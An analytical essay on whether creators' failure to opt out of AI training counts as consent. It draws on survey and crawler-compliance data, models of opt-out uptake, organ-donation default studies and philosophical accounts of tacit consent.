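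The answers suggest that the share who object to training is well below the 95% who want companies to ask first, at least among academic authors, who often care more about being read and cited than about royalties. Illustrators, whose clients may replace them with an image generator, could well answer differently. Accepting these offers also doesn't mean accepting unlicensed crawling, which comes with no payment and no limits on what the model reproduces. Only 3% of MIT Press's respondents accepted training on those terms.

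Half of MIT Press's respondents attached conditions, which ordinary robots.txt rules can't express. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching conditions to the work and checking them each time someone asks a model for output. A musician could then allow educational uses but forbid imitations of their voice. The proposal covers uses of a finished model, so a musician who objects to training would still need a way to refuse it.

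### The UK consultation

The British government invited anyone to say how copyright law should treat AI training, and received 11,520 responses between December 2024 and February 2025. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported the preferences of people who used the online form. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added the preferences the government could identify in 1,410 emails.

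| Option | Online responses | All responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
| 1: Require a licence in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2: Allow data mining, with no right to refuse | 0.5% | "Very low" |
| 3: Allow data mining unless the rightholder opts out | 3% | 3% |
| No preference stated | 1.5% | Not given |

Option 3, the government's preferred option at the time, would have introduced an opt-out similar to the EU's. Options 0 and 1 are similar, because the government says that copyright law would stay largely the same under option 1. Together they drew 91% of all responses. The fall from 88% to 81% comes from the emails. If both percentages are shares of all responses, roughly three in ten emails backed option 1, about as many backed option 0, and most of the rest named no option.

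These figures are weak evidence of what creators as a whole think, because respondents chose whether to reply. A photographer who doesn't mind AI training has little reason to fill in a government form about it. The government acknowledges that the results partly reflect how many individual creators and creative businesses replied. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured options 2 and 3, so the percentages would have been different if more of them had replied.

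Campaigns also contributed. More than 3,000 responses, which the government describes as just under a third, used template letters or survey answers. Even if all of those had backed option 1, excluding them would still leave more than 70% of the remaining responses in support. The templates therefore don't explain the result, but the other respondents still aren't a representative sample.

Respondents also disagreed about how many rightholders would opt out. Many technology companies expected so many refusals that option 3 would be of little use to them. Creators' organisations expected individuals to struggle to refuse, and one template response warned that small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights. The government considered the outcome too uncertain to forecast. The companies and the creators' organisations seem to have been describing different rightholders, since web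 measurements show that about half of news publishers block AI crawlers but only 1.3% of ordinary websites in Lawenda's five countries opt out.

### Photographers who left

A 2024 study by Peukert and colleagues, cited by Meng Liu, found that photographers whose images were in an AI training dataset left the platform at a higher rate and uploaded less. Leaving is stronger evidence of objection than a poll answer, because a photographer who leaves gives up an audience. But it is weak evidence about the photographers who stayed, since some may also have objected but needed the audience more.

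Opt-out rates also miss people who leave a platform. If 50 of a platform's 1,000 photographers deleted their accounts over AI training and 30 others switched training off, the platform would report 30 refusals among 950 accounts, or 3.2%, although 80 of the original 1,000, or 8%, had acted against the training. The reported rate would leave out the photographers who objected most strongly.

### The symmetry test

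If not opting out counts as agreeing to AI training, then not opting in should count as refusing it. YouTube has a setting that allows other companies to train on a creator's videos, and it is off by default. By this reasoning, a video maker who has never opened that setting or edited the robots.txt file on a personal website would have refused AI training on YouTube and agreed to it on the website. The simpler explanation is that this person has not decided about either.

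MIT Press's survey shows how much can depend on the rule for counting silence. The press did not ask for binding answers, but its numbers can be counted with silence as either a yes or a no. The table counts authors who would allow training, with or without conditions, as a yes, and the remaining third as a no.

| Rule | Authors counted as agreeing | Share of the 6,000 asked |
|---|---|---|
| Silence means no | About 480 | 8% |
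| Silence means yes | About 5,700 | 95% |

Both rules probably misjudge many of the 5,150 authors who did not reply. If these authors were divided in the same way as those who replied, about 1,750 would be objectors whom the second rule counts as agreeing, and about 2,900 would be willing, usually on conditions, whom the first rule counts as refusing. The real numbers would differ, because some authors would have answered if they had known that silence would count against them.

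A good reply to the symmetry test is that the meaning of silence can depend on the question. People who stay quiet when the chair of a meeting asks for objections accept the proposal, and the same people can decline by staying quiet when the chair asks for volunteers, without contradicting themselves. So the test shows that silence doesn't reveal an opinion the person held before the question came up, but not that silence can never count as agreement. This reply applies only to people who heard the question and knew the rule.

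What silence does reveal can be written down. Let v be what the use is worth to a person, in money, with a negative value if they mind it. Let c be what it costs them to respond, counting time and trouble. They respond only if it is worth the cost:

```
silent under an opt-out:   v > -c
silent under an opt-in:    v <  c
silent under both:        -c < v < c
```

Suppose an author would pay $10 to keep a book out of a training dataset, but finding and completing the form would take $15 worth of effort. The author would stay silent under either system, but the developer would use the book under an opt-out and leave it out under an opt-in, even though v is −10 in both cases. If the form took one click, perhaps 10 cents' worth of effort, silence under an opt-out would be good evidence that the author barely minds. For someone who has never heard of the form, c is in effect unlimited and silence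 is no evidence.

Cambridge could test this on its own authors. It licenses books already in print for AI only if the author agrees, but Denne explained in 2025 that its new contracts included an AI licensing clause, which the press removed if an author asked. An author who ignored the email about an older book and then signed a new contract unchanged would have allowed AI licensing for the new book but not the older one. Signing is a stronger sign of consent than not replying, because the author has at least been shown the clause. If Cambridge published how many authors asked it to remove the clause and how many never answered the email, outsiders could compare the two defaults among authors with the same publisher.

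## Is low uptake a sign of indifference, friction or ignorance?

How many people opt out of AI training depends on how many object to it, how many of those know they can refuse, and how many then do it. A simple model multiplies the three shares:

```
U = D × A × C
```

Uptake can be low because few of the people able to opt out object to AI training (indifference), because few objectors know about the option (ignorance), or because few of the objectors who know about it go on to opt out (friction).

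We can't tell from an uptake rate alone whether website owners don't mind AI training, find it hard to opt out or don't know they can. Lawenda found that 1.3% of websites in five countries opt out. That would happen if 2% of owners object and about two thirds of them opt out, or if 80% object and only one in sixty of them opts out. If only owners who object opt out, at least 1.3% must object. The true share could be lower, because some owners may block AI crawlers only to reduce traffic. Liu and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of AI crawlers overwhelming smaller websites.

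### The model applied to artists

The artist survey by Liu and colleagues provides rough values. A is 0.41, the share who had heard of robots.txt. C is 0.29, because 11 of the 38 artists who knew about the file and had a website had used it. D is 0.75 for the question about robots.txt and 0.97 for the question about any way to block AI crawlers.

```
75% object:  0.75 × 0.41 × 0.29 = 0.09
97% object:  0.97 × 0.41 × 0.29 = 0.12
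```

The predicted uptake of 9% to 12% is close to the 12% on real artists' websites whose hosts allowed a refusal. But the calculation subtracts artists who don't mind AI training twice. The 27 artists who knew about robots.txt and hadn't used it already include any who don't mind, and multiplying by D removes them again. If 75% of the 38 objected, 11 of about 28 informed objectors had refused, so C would be 0.39 and uptake would be 12%. Corrected this way, the calculation gives 12% for every possible value of D, so we can't infer from the artists' behaviour how many of them object.

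The other inputs are rough too. A comes from all the artists in the survey, and objectors may be more likely than others to know about robots.txt. About 10% of those who had heard of the file couldn't explain what it does. With a sample of only 38, the true rate behind the 11/38 figure could plausibly be between 17% and 45%, which would put uptake between 7% and 19%.

### Adding platforms that refuse by default

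The model needs another term where a platform refuses on its customers' behalf:

```
U = P × K + (1 − P) × D × A × C
```

P is the share of sites on such platforms and K is the share of those sites that keep the refusal. On Lawenda's Czech list, the shop platform Shoptet accounts for 2.98 of the 3.82 percentage points of opt-outs. About 60.3% of its shops carry the refusal, so Shoptet must host about 4.9% of the listed sites. The other sites opt out at a rate of 0.88%:

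```
0.049 × 0.603 + 0.951 × 0.0088 = 0.038
```

K says almost nothing about how many merchants object, so anyone estimating D from Czech data should start from the 0.88%, not from 3.82%.

### How much ignorance explains

Newton-Rex attributes the gap between creators' poll answers and their use of opt-outs mainly to ignorance, but friction would produce the same gap. The Udemy teachers who heard about their opt-out too late are better evidence for his explanation.

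Another of Newton-Rex's figures counts against the argument. In February 2024, fifteen months after ChatGPT's release, more than 40% of the 100 largest English-language news sites blocked no AI crawlers. Newton-Rex notes that these companies are the most likely to know about opt-outs. If they did know, they had a reason other than ignorance for not blocking.

The artist survey better shows how much ignorance matters. If all the artists had known about robots.txt and used it as often as the informed ones, uptake would have risen from 12% to 29%. Even then, about two thirds of the artists who wanted to block AI crawlers would not have done so.

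Ignorance may matter more among ordinary website owners, who have less reason than artists to follow the dispute over AI. Lawenda's data can't settle the question because they don't cover what the owners know or want.

### One click, many steps

Skill clearly matters, since 17% of artists on Squarespace used its switch to refuse AI crawlers, while none refused them on paid Wix, where they had to edit robots.txt by hand. But customers have to find a switch before they can click it, and very few developers left The Stack even though leaving took just two clicks.

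Refusing once is rarely enough. Newton-Rex, who is also a composer, lists the places that hold one person's music or writing, including SoundCloud, Facebook, Spotify, Apple Music, Medium, two music publishers and several newspapers. Refusing everywhere would mean finding out how to refuse on each one and repeating the process for every new piece. Someone with an independent 90% chance of completing a refusal in each of ten places would have only a 35% chance of completing all ten. A survey that checks one website would miss most of that difficulty.

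People also put off the decision. According to Newton-Rex, rightholders may first think seriously about generative AI when they receive an opt-out notice, and some prefer to wait because they worry about disappearing from search results. Under an opt-out system, waiting has the same effect as agreeing, at least until the company trains its next model.

Online advertising has had an opt-out for much longer than AI training. In 2010 the American advertising industry introduced AdChoices, an icon on ads that links to a website where people can opt out of ads targeted using their browsing history. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) used transaction data from an ad exchange, a marketplace where advertisers buy space on web pages. It found that only 0.23% of the ads shown in the United States went to users who had opted out, even though people express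 strong concern about privacy in surveys. This is a share of ads, so it would differ from the share of people who opted out if those people see more or fewer ads than others.

Users who opted out tended to be more technically skilled, and opt-out rates were higher in older and wealthier cities. This pattern fits friction or ignorance better than indifference, although skilled users may also care more about privacy because they understand the tracking. Ads shown to users who had opted out sold for 52% less than comparable ads, which cost publishers and the exchange about $8.58 in lost spending per opted-out user. The industry therefore had little reason to encourage people to use the icon.

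### Organ donation and the effect of a default

Defaults can change what people choose even when everyone knows about the choice and can make it with one click. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and a second imagined moving to one where people were donors unless they declined. A third group had no default and had to choose.

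| Default | Agreed to donate | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Not a donor | 42% | 58% |
| Donor | 82% | 18% |
| None | 79% | 21% |

The group without a default gives the best estimate of what people wanted, and 79% of that group agreed to donate. The opt-out came close to this, with 82% agreeing. Under the opt-in only 42% agreed, so about half of the willing donors stayed with a default they would not have chosen.

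Like the opt-in group, most artists whose host allows AI training unless they refuse seem to want something other than the default. If they reacted the same way, only about half of the objectors would refuse, even if all of them knew about a one-click switch. The refusal rate among artists who had heard of robots.txt and could apparently edit it was 38%, so some of what looks like friction may be inertia that a simpler button wouldn't remove.

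The comparison is rough because the donation question was hypothetical and because, as Johnson and Goldstein point out, many people find it stressful to think about organ donation. That isn't true of website settings. *In the Literature* (2005), a summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, also cautions that the sample was small. With about 54 people in each group, the true figure behind the 42% could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 55%.

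Johnson and Goldstein suggest three reasons why defaults affect choices: people may take the default as a recommendation, want to avoid the effort of deciding, or feel a change as a loss. The first reason could apply to Squarespace's customers if they assumed the company had left the AI switch off because most sites were better off that way.

Organ donor rates differ more between countries than between the groups in the experiment. In four European countries with an opt-in, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) of people had agreed to donate. In most of the countries with an opt-out, fewer than 2% had declined. Johnson and Goldstein attribute some of the difference to the forms, phone calls and letters that people needed to change their status. A refusal rate under 2% is therefore poor evidence that the other 98% approved.

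The Dutch case also shows that information may not be enough. When the Netherlands created its donor register in 1998, it ran a large education campaign and sent more than 12 million letters asking people to register, in a country of 15.8 million. The share who had agreed to donate did not change. Registering as a donor under an opt-in system is like refusing AI training under an opt-out system, since both require people to act against the default. Telling every website owner about robots.txt might likewise increase opt-outs by less than we would expect from the awareness figures.

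The default had a much smaller effect on actual donations. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had 16.4 donors per million people, compared with 14.1 in opt-in countries. Families could still object, and some doctors hesitated to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, describes presumed consent as one of many factors and recommends investing in the hospital systems that carry out transplants.

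### Futility and whether crawlers obey

Some people may know how to opt out but not bother because they expect AI companies to ignore them. In the model this lowers C, as friction does, but a simpler opt-out would not fix it. Among the artists who first heard of robots.txt in the survey, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it, citing the money at stake, the companies' record and the lack of legal enforcement. One asked why a "polite notice on a website" would stop companies that copyright had not stopped.

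Most of the doubters still wanted to use the file, though. Since 75% of the whole group said they would probably adopt it, at least 52% must have both doubted it and wanted to use it. But saying yes in a survey takes little effort, and doubt may matter more when artists have to find out how to use the file. Lawenda cites research on online privacy in which less cynical people protected themselves more, but more skilled people did not.

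The doubts are only partly justified. Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one with a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers and one with a file that disallowed each AI crawler by name. They logged visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Five training crawlers visited. Those run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file, but ByteDance's read it and ignored it.

Programs that fetch pages to answer a user's question did worse at obeying robots.txt. In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Meta's assistant and thousands of apps in ChatGPT's store to open pages on the test sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's own fetchers obeyed the file. The apps used 23 other crawlers, of which only one obeyed it properly and 20 never requested it.

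In a second test, Kim and colleagues (2025, cited by Lawenda) changed the robots.txt rules on their institution's website, which was busier than the site in the first test, and examined 40 days of visits by 130 bots that identified themselves. The bots obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations may come from impostors, since research cited by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues traced part of the disobedience to programs using another crawler's name.

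Companies' policies have changed since then. According to PPC Land, OpenAI now says that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user starts each visit, and Perplexity takes the same position for its fetcher. Anthropic says all three of its bots obey robots.txt. PPC Land also reports a finding by TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. A new fetcher can appear to comply only because few sites have a rule against it yet.

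Artists who only want to keep their pictures out of training data therefore have better reason to use robots.txt than most artists in the survey believed, at least against the largest companies. It is much weaker against fetchers, and it can't protect works that reach developers without being crawled. Newton-Rex gives the example of Meta's smart glasses, whose cameras can photograph a painting.

Site owners who distrust robots.txt can block crawlers at the server instead. Liu and colleagues found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two Anthropic crawlers this way in October 2024, and only 35 of those also had a robots.txt rule against them. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 32% of the sites it tested refused to serve at least one program with an AI company's name, while only 13% disallowed training crawlers in robots.txt. Doubts about whether robots.txt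 works may therefore explain why some sites have no rule against AI crawlers, but not why a site doesn't refuse them at all.

Many of these blocks have nothing to do with distrust or AI. Sites protected by the security company Akamai blocked an unknown bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, so most of their blocks seem to come from general protection against bots. Sites on Cloudflare blocked the unknown bot 0.9% of the time and ChatGPT-User 27% of the time. Those blocks target AI, but some may come from Cloudflare's default settings.

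### People who accept training, or have reasons to allow it

Some people don't block AI crawlers because they don't mind them or expect to benefit. Open-source developers may have little desire to opt out, since none of the 50 people interviewed about The Stack wanted to, but this applies only to code they had already decided to share.

Other owners, such as the start-ups that Mehri and colleagues examined, want AI systems to find them. A few go further and explicitly invite AI crawlers. *terms.txt* cites Cloudflare data showing that sites disallow OpenAI's GPTBot more often than any other AI crawler, and also explicitly allow it more often than any other. Some of the sites that allow it are shops, and Liu and colleagues think their owners may hope for more visitors. Explicitly allowing a crawler is much better evidence of acceptance than having no rule about it.

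Site owners may also overestimate how many visitors they would gain. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in it on only 1% of visits. Owners who accept because they hope for traffic might be more willing to refuse if they knew this.

The definition of D is a poor fit for publishers that stay in Google's AI Overviews because they would lose readers if they left on their own. A publisher that would refuse if refusing had no downside counts as an objector, even if the loss of readers makes staying in the better choice. The resulting low C reflects a sensible business decision rather than a lack of skill or time.

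### Which explanation fits which group

Putting the evidence into the model's terms shows how much is still unknown.

| Group | Object (D) | Know of the option (A) | Refuse if they object and know (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed artists | 75–97% | 41% | 30–39% |
| German Facebook and Instagram users | Up to 93% | At most 73% | Unknown |
| Established news publishers | At least half | Probably nearly all | At least half |
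| Developers interviewed about The Stack | 0 of 50 | All | Does not apply |
| Owners of ordinary websites | At least about 1% | Unknown | Unknown |

Indifference is a poor explanation for the artists' low uptake. Ignorance cuts it by a factor of about 2.4, and failure to act, through lack of skill, inertia or doubt, cuts it by a further factor of 2.6 to 3.4. Publishers probably know they can opt out, and their choice depends mainly on money. The German users' answers suggest that ignorance played a part. For ordinary websites, which make up most of the web, the explanation could be indifference, friction or ignorance.

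### An experiment that would separate them

A hosting company could find out by dividing a sample of its customers at random into three groups. The first would see nothing new. The second would see a message, on logging in, that explained the existing opt-out. The third would have to answer yes or no to AI training before continuing, with neither answer preselected. If the message reaches everyone in the second group, their uptake is D × C, while the third group's answers give D. The three rates then determine the three unknowns:

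```
D = required choice
C = message ÷ required choice
A = no message ÷ message
```

For example, if the rates were 12%, 29% and 80%, A would be 0.41, C 0.36 and D 0.80. The next table shows what the company would see in three invented groups of owners that each start with 1.3% uptake.

| Main reason for low uptake | D | A | C | No message | Message | Required choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
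| Indifference | 2% | 80% | 80% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2% |
| Ignorance | 80% | 2% | 80% | 1.3% | 64% | 80% |
| Friction or futility | 80% | 80% | 2% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 80% |

Two more groups would separate the effect of friction from that of believing an opt-out is futile. One would get the message with a button that opts out at once, and the other would get the same button with a promise that the host will also block the crawlers at its servers. Any extra opt-outs with the button would measure the effect of reducing effort, and any further increase with the promise would measure the effect of reducing doubt. About 1,800 owners per group would usually be enough to detect a doubling of uptake from 1.3% to 2.6%, so a host could run all five groups with 9,000 customers.

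The message would need careful wording, because calling the opt-out a "quick win", as the artist survey did, could persuade people as well as inform them. The required choice would also need an option for people who haven't decided. When Virginia made residents choose whether to be organ donors, about 24% of the first million said they were undecided, and making them answer yes or no would have produced a value of D that didn't describe them.

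Lawenda suggests the cheaper alternative of studying what happens when a platform changes its default, as Shoptet did in 2026. Researchers would also have to ask the merchants whether they noticed the change and whether they agreed with it.

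## When does saying nothing count as consent?

A hosting company that ran this experiment would learn how many of its customers object to AI training, but not how many have consented to it. Consent is an act rather than an attitude, so people can consent reluctantly to something they object to. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a set of study notes, gives the example of someone who consents only because it would be embarrassing to be the lone objector.

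In a 1976 article, the philosopher A. John Simmons explained when silence counts as consent. By his standard, most people who haven't opted out of AI training have not consented to it. A smaller group, who knew about an easy opt-out in time and didn't use it, probably have.

### The meeting where nobody objects

John Locke held that anyone who lives in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. Simmons thought this stretched the idea too far, and used an everyday case to work out what tacit consent requires.

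At the end of a board meeting, Chairman Jones announces that the next one will be on Tuesday at 8:00 instead of the usual Thursday, and that everyone must attend. He asks for objections, and nobody speaks. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, concludes that the board members have consented, giving Jones a new right and themselves a duty to attend on Tuesday. Simmons calls their consent tacit only because they gave it by staying silent. Like any other consent, it has to be knowing, intentional and voluntary.

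Silence counts as consent only under five conditions. The board members must know that consent is at issue, have a reasonable time to object and know how to do it, and know when that time ends. Objecting must also be reasonably easy, and it must not have extremely harmful consequences for them. Silence would not be consent if objectors had to cut off an arm, or if they always lost their jobs and went to prison. Nor would it be consent if they had to turn a perfect back handspring, which is harmless but beyond most people. But a board member who keeps quiet out of nervousness, or for fear of losing a lift to the station, has still consented.

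Simmons also separates consent from acts that only "imply" it. Some of these acts show that a person would have agreed if asked. Others create the same duty as consent but for a different reason. For example, someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions without ever having consented to them, because they are taking part in a game that depends on everyone accepting them. Similarly, a developer who uses a coding assistant trained on other people's public code may, out of fairness, owe it to them to leave their own code in the dataset. This argument applies equally to developers who have opted out, so the number of opt-outs doesn't affect it.

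Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends a more lenient reading of Locke, in which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can overturn. On that reading, an AI company could start by presuming that silent site owners agree, but it would have to address the polls in which creators say companies must ask first.

### A website, a dataset and an email

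The table applies Simmons's conditions to three people who have not refused AI training.

| Condition | Owner of a small site with no robots.txt | Developer whose code is in The Stack | User emailed about new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that consent is at issue | Only if they follow news about AI crawlers | Only if they have heard of the dataset | Only if they read the email |
| Has time to object and knows how | Not if a crawler comes before they learn of it | Four days for the first model, longer for later ones | Varies; GitHub gave 30 days |
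| Knows when the time ends | No | Only if they saw the cut-off date | Yes, if the email gives a date |
| Can object easily | Not if the host offers no way to refuse | Yes for repository owners, no for other contributors | One setting at GitHub, a longer form at Meta |
| Won't suffer badly for objecting | Yes, for training crawlers | Yes | Yes, unless the only way to object is to leave |

The site owner's silence is the weakest evidence of consent. Nobody has asked the owner of a guesthouse website, and crawlers don't announce when they will visit or when a developer will start training on the pages. A newspaper with web staff comes much closer to consenting when it says nothing, because it knows which crawlers collect training data and can tell them to stay out with two lines of text. It doesn't know when the next crawl will come either, but it knows that any day could be its last chance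 to refuse. If the newspaper has discussed GPTBot and decided not to block it, its silence is probably consent.

People at a board meeting also understand that silence counts as agreement to a motion, but there is no such shared understanding on the web. Whatever its legal effect, a missing refusal means no preference under both Content Signals and the shared signal of October 2026, rather than consent.

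Whether a developer's silence counts as consent depends mostly on what they had heard about the dataset. A repository owner who found their code with the lookup tool before the cut-off and left it there has consented by Simmons's standard, since opting out was easy. Silence before the first model is much weaker evidence of consent, because developers had so little time to hear of the dataset. Contributors who don't own the repository can't refuse, so their silence is never consent, however well informed they are.

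An email about new terms can meet every condition, but only for people who read it, and most Facebook users in noyb's German survey didn't remember Meta's. Some platforms also offer no training setting, so users can object only by closing their accounts. Simmons thinks silence isn't consent if dissenters have to resign and give up their company benefits. A photographer who finds most of their clients on such a platform is in a similar position, while someone who posts holiday pictures there could leave without losing much.

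Simmons's board members deal with one chairman and one question. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that people deal with far too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one separately. He adds that harm often comes from combining pieces of information that seemed harmless when the person gave them away, so even careful people can't judge each request on its own. If opting out takes five minutes per company, opting out of 40 companies takes more than three hours, and some will change their terms the following year. A person's silence might pass Simmons's test at each company even if they had no realistic chance of opting out of them all. Solove concludes that the law can't rely on individual consent alone and also needs rules about what companies may do with the data.

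### Objecting after the model exists

Suppose Jones had held the Tuesday meeting without telling anyone, and asked for objections on Wednesday. The board members' silence might mean that they forgave him, but it couldn't give him permission for a meeting he had already held. Similarly, if a developer first hears of a dataset after a company has trained a model on it, their silence from then on could at most count as consent to later models.

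In the NixOS discussion *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, the contributor who wanted to opt out argued that doing so had no downside and might at least keep the code out of future models. Someone who stays silent because it seems too late to opt out has given up rather than agreed.

Refusing late is a bigger problem for AI training than for most uses of a work. Hutiri and colleagues point out that agreeing to training means agreeing to every later use of the model, indefinitely.

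Simmons doesn't separately require that objections have an effect, perhaps because board members can assume they will. Many artists can't assume that, because they doubt that AI companies respect robots.txt. If Jones had ignored every objection for years, his board's silence would be poor evidence of consent too.

### Silence in hospitals

Medical researchers have written this requirement into their own rules for opt-outs. Hospitals often keep tissue left over from operations and biopsies, which researchers would like to use without asking each patient to sign a form. Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2012), in *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks*, accept an opt-out only if patients know that inclusion is the default, get adequate information, and have a genuine way to object, with the hospital recording any objection. They call this a "thick" opt-out and anything less "thin". Posters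 or leaflets in a waiting room aren't enough. A web page that lists crawler names is arguably more like a poster than a conversation with a patient.

A randomised trial in six Dutch hospitals shows that the number of refusals is a poor measure of whether people knew about the use of their tissue. *A Randomised Controlled Trial of Consent Procedures* (Rebers, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2016) assigned 1,319 patients to one of three procedures. In the ordinary opt-out, staff told patients nothing in person about the use of their tissue. In the other two, staff explained it and handed out a leaflet with a form, which patients returned to refuse in one procedure and to agree in the other.

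| Procedure | Patients | Actively refused | Tissue researchers could use | Knew the hospital might store tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary opt-out | 445 | 0 | 100% | 30% |
| Opt-out with an explanation | 434 | 1 | 99.8% | 71% |
| Opt-in with an explanation | 440 | 1 | 60.7% | 71% |

The last column covers only the patients who answered a questionnaire six weeks later, about half of the total. Explaining the opt-out more than doubled the share who knew about it and led to one extra refusal. The refusals alone would not have shown which patients had been informed.

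In this trial, treating silence as consent matched what most patients wanted done with their tissue. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 95% said that researchers could use it, so the 172 patients in the opt-in group who never returned the form were probably not refusing. Even so, 53% of respondents preferred to be asked for their agreement first, as most creators do for AI training. The 95% figure can't be applied to AI training, because patients may trust hospital research much more than artists trust AI companies.

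Organ donation raises the same question about silence. In *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, Saunders (2012) argues that people who don't opt out have actually consented, because consent is an act and silence can be that act. Officials therefore don't have to guess what the dead person thought. Williams and Manson (2022) explain in *‘Take my kidneys but not my corneas’* that Saunders compares the state to the chairperson of a meeting. A legitimate authority may decide what counts as consent, as long as people can know the rule. It is hard to say who would have that authority over the whole web. An AI company can't simply claim it, because the company has an interest in the answer.

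Saunders (2023), in *Opt‐out, mandated choice and informed consent*, also asks for more than an announcement. He suggests that the state could write to everyone, enclosing information and a form that only objectors need to return. He concedes that opt-out systems without enough public education may not produce informed consent, but points out that forcing people to choose doesn't guarantee it either, since many tick boxes on cookie notices without reading them. That weakens the case for treating every click on a chatbot's pop-up as better consent than silence after a clear letter. Platforms could meet Saunders's standard because they have their users' contact details, but a company that crawls millions of websites would find it much harder.

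Douglas MacKay disagrees that silence is enough. He argues in *Opt-out and consent* (2015) that opt-out policies don't secure people's actual consent and so don't respect their right to decide, although governments may have other good reasons to adopt them. In *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies*, MacKay and Robinson also find it morally problematic for governments to raise registration rates with nudges such as defaults. If they are right, a company that relies on opt-outs could at best argue that the benefits of AI training outweigh the lack of consent.

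De Wispelaere (2011), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, takes a middle position. He thinks a consent procedure should be "minimally approval-tracking", meaning that its results match what people really want more often than some threshold, such as half the time. Opt-out organ donation does well on this test. Williams and Manson report that about 80% of people in England supported donation before it adopted an opt-out, but only 39% had registered as donors.

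AI training does much worse on this test, at least among German users of Meta's platforms, few of whom wanted the company to use their data. The result could change if not minding counts as approval. But to pass, a company has to find out what the silent people want, because reporting how few people refused isn't enough.

Williams and Manson add that silence doesn't specify what someone is consenting to. In the UK, 15% of registered donors exclude at least one organ or tissue, most often their corneas. They can do this on the form, but someone who stays silent donates everything the law covers. Similarly, an illustrator might accept a model that describes pictures but not one that imitates them, and can't make that distinction by leaving out a robots.txt rule.

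### Uses that may need no consent

Another defence of opt-outs doesn't rely on consent. In *Normative consent and organ donation*, Saunders (2011) borrows an idea from the philosopher David Estlund: if it would be wrong for someone to refuse, it doesn't matter that they haven't agreed, though an explicit refusal may still be binding. A dead person no longer needs their kidneys and the patient waiting for one may die, so on this view it doesn't matter whether a silent person consented. According to Saunders, Potts, Verheijde and colleagues replied that such a policy would take organs from people it shouldn't and was a recipe for totalitarianism.

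To apply the argument to AI training, a company would have to show that refusing is wrong. That seems hard when an illustrator refuses to supply pictures to an image generator that may compete for the same clients. It is easier to imagine that refusing would be wrong if the model helps diagnose rare diseases. But the duty is disputed even in medicine. Giesbertz and colleagues note the objection that people already support research through their taxes, and that they could have an equal duty to support many other good causes.

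A simpler version of the argument is that some uses are harmless enough to go ahead unless someone objects. Search engines have long worked this way, indexing pages unless the owners block them. The argument only works if refusing is easy and effective, so it fails when an artist's web host offers no way to refuse or a crawler ignores robots.txt. It also weakens as the stakes rise. Giesbertz and colleagues would require an opt-in for high-risk research, controversial techniques, sensitive tissue and vulnerable patients. By analogy, an opt-out seems unsuitable for conversations in which people tell a chatbot about their health, even if a company could justify one for public product descriptions.

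### Publishing as permission

Other defenders of training say that creators gave permission when they published. The argument is strongest for code under a permissive licence, because the creator explicitly chose the licence. The MIT licence that NixOS uses grants permission to deal in the software "without restriction", provided that copies include the copyright notice. Someone who grants permission this broad accepts that others will use the code in ways they didn't foresee. One participant in the NixOS discussion said they had learned to imagine their worst enemy using the code, and to publish only if the benefit to everyone else was worth it.

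The contributor who objected saw no contradiction in wanting people to benefit from the code while keeping it out of a training dataset. The contributor also argued that the dataset breaks the licence by separating files from their copyright notices. In *Opt-out form*, a commenter accepts that another permissive licence, Apache 2.0, is "effectively consent so far as copyright goes", but doubts that it amounts to informed consent, the standard in medical research. The commenter's reasons are that the licence was about twenty years old and that developers had no licence that let them decide about AI training separately.

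Both sides have a point, because a broad licence can permit a use that the developer would have refused if asked, just as a board member can consent to a meeting they don't want. I find this argument persuasive for developers who chose the licence themselves, but weaker for contributors who accepted a project's licence years before anyone trained models on code. It doesn't apply to files with no licence, which The Stack has included since version 2.

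Putting a page on the open web without a licence is much weaker evidence of consent. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, another set of study notes, describes a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. People typically enter to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. Raz defines consent as behaviour, which can be inaction, that a person undertakes in the belief that it will change what someone else may do. A photographer who put up a portfolio in 2012 expected people to look at it, but can't have believed that this gave AI companies permission to train image generators.

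Someone who posts the same portfolio today, knowing that crawlers will collect it, is closer to consenting. But they may have decided that they need clients more than they mind the crawlers. By Simmons's standard, posting it doesn't count as consent if staying off the web would be extremely harmful to them, as it would be for many working photographers.

### Consent through someone else

Creators could also avoid deciding on every request by letting someone decide for them. Simmons's examples of consent include letting a friend handle one's financial affairs. The friend's decisions then count because of the earlier agreement, which has to cover that kind of decision.

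Platforms often lack such an agreement. A merchant who rents a shop from Shoptet has asked it to run a website, but it's doubtful that this includes refusing AI training on the merchant's behalf. It's also doubtful that users have agreed to let a platform license their posts for training under its terms if they had no reason to expect that when they joined.

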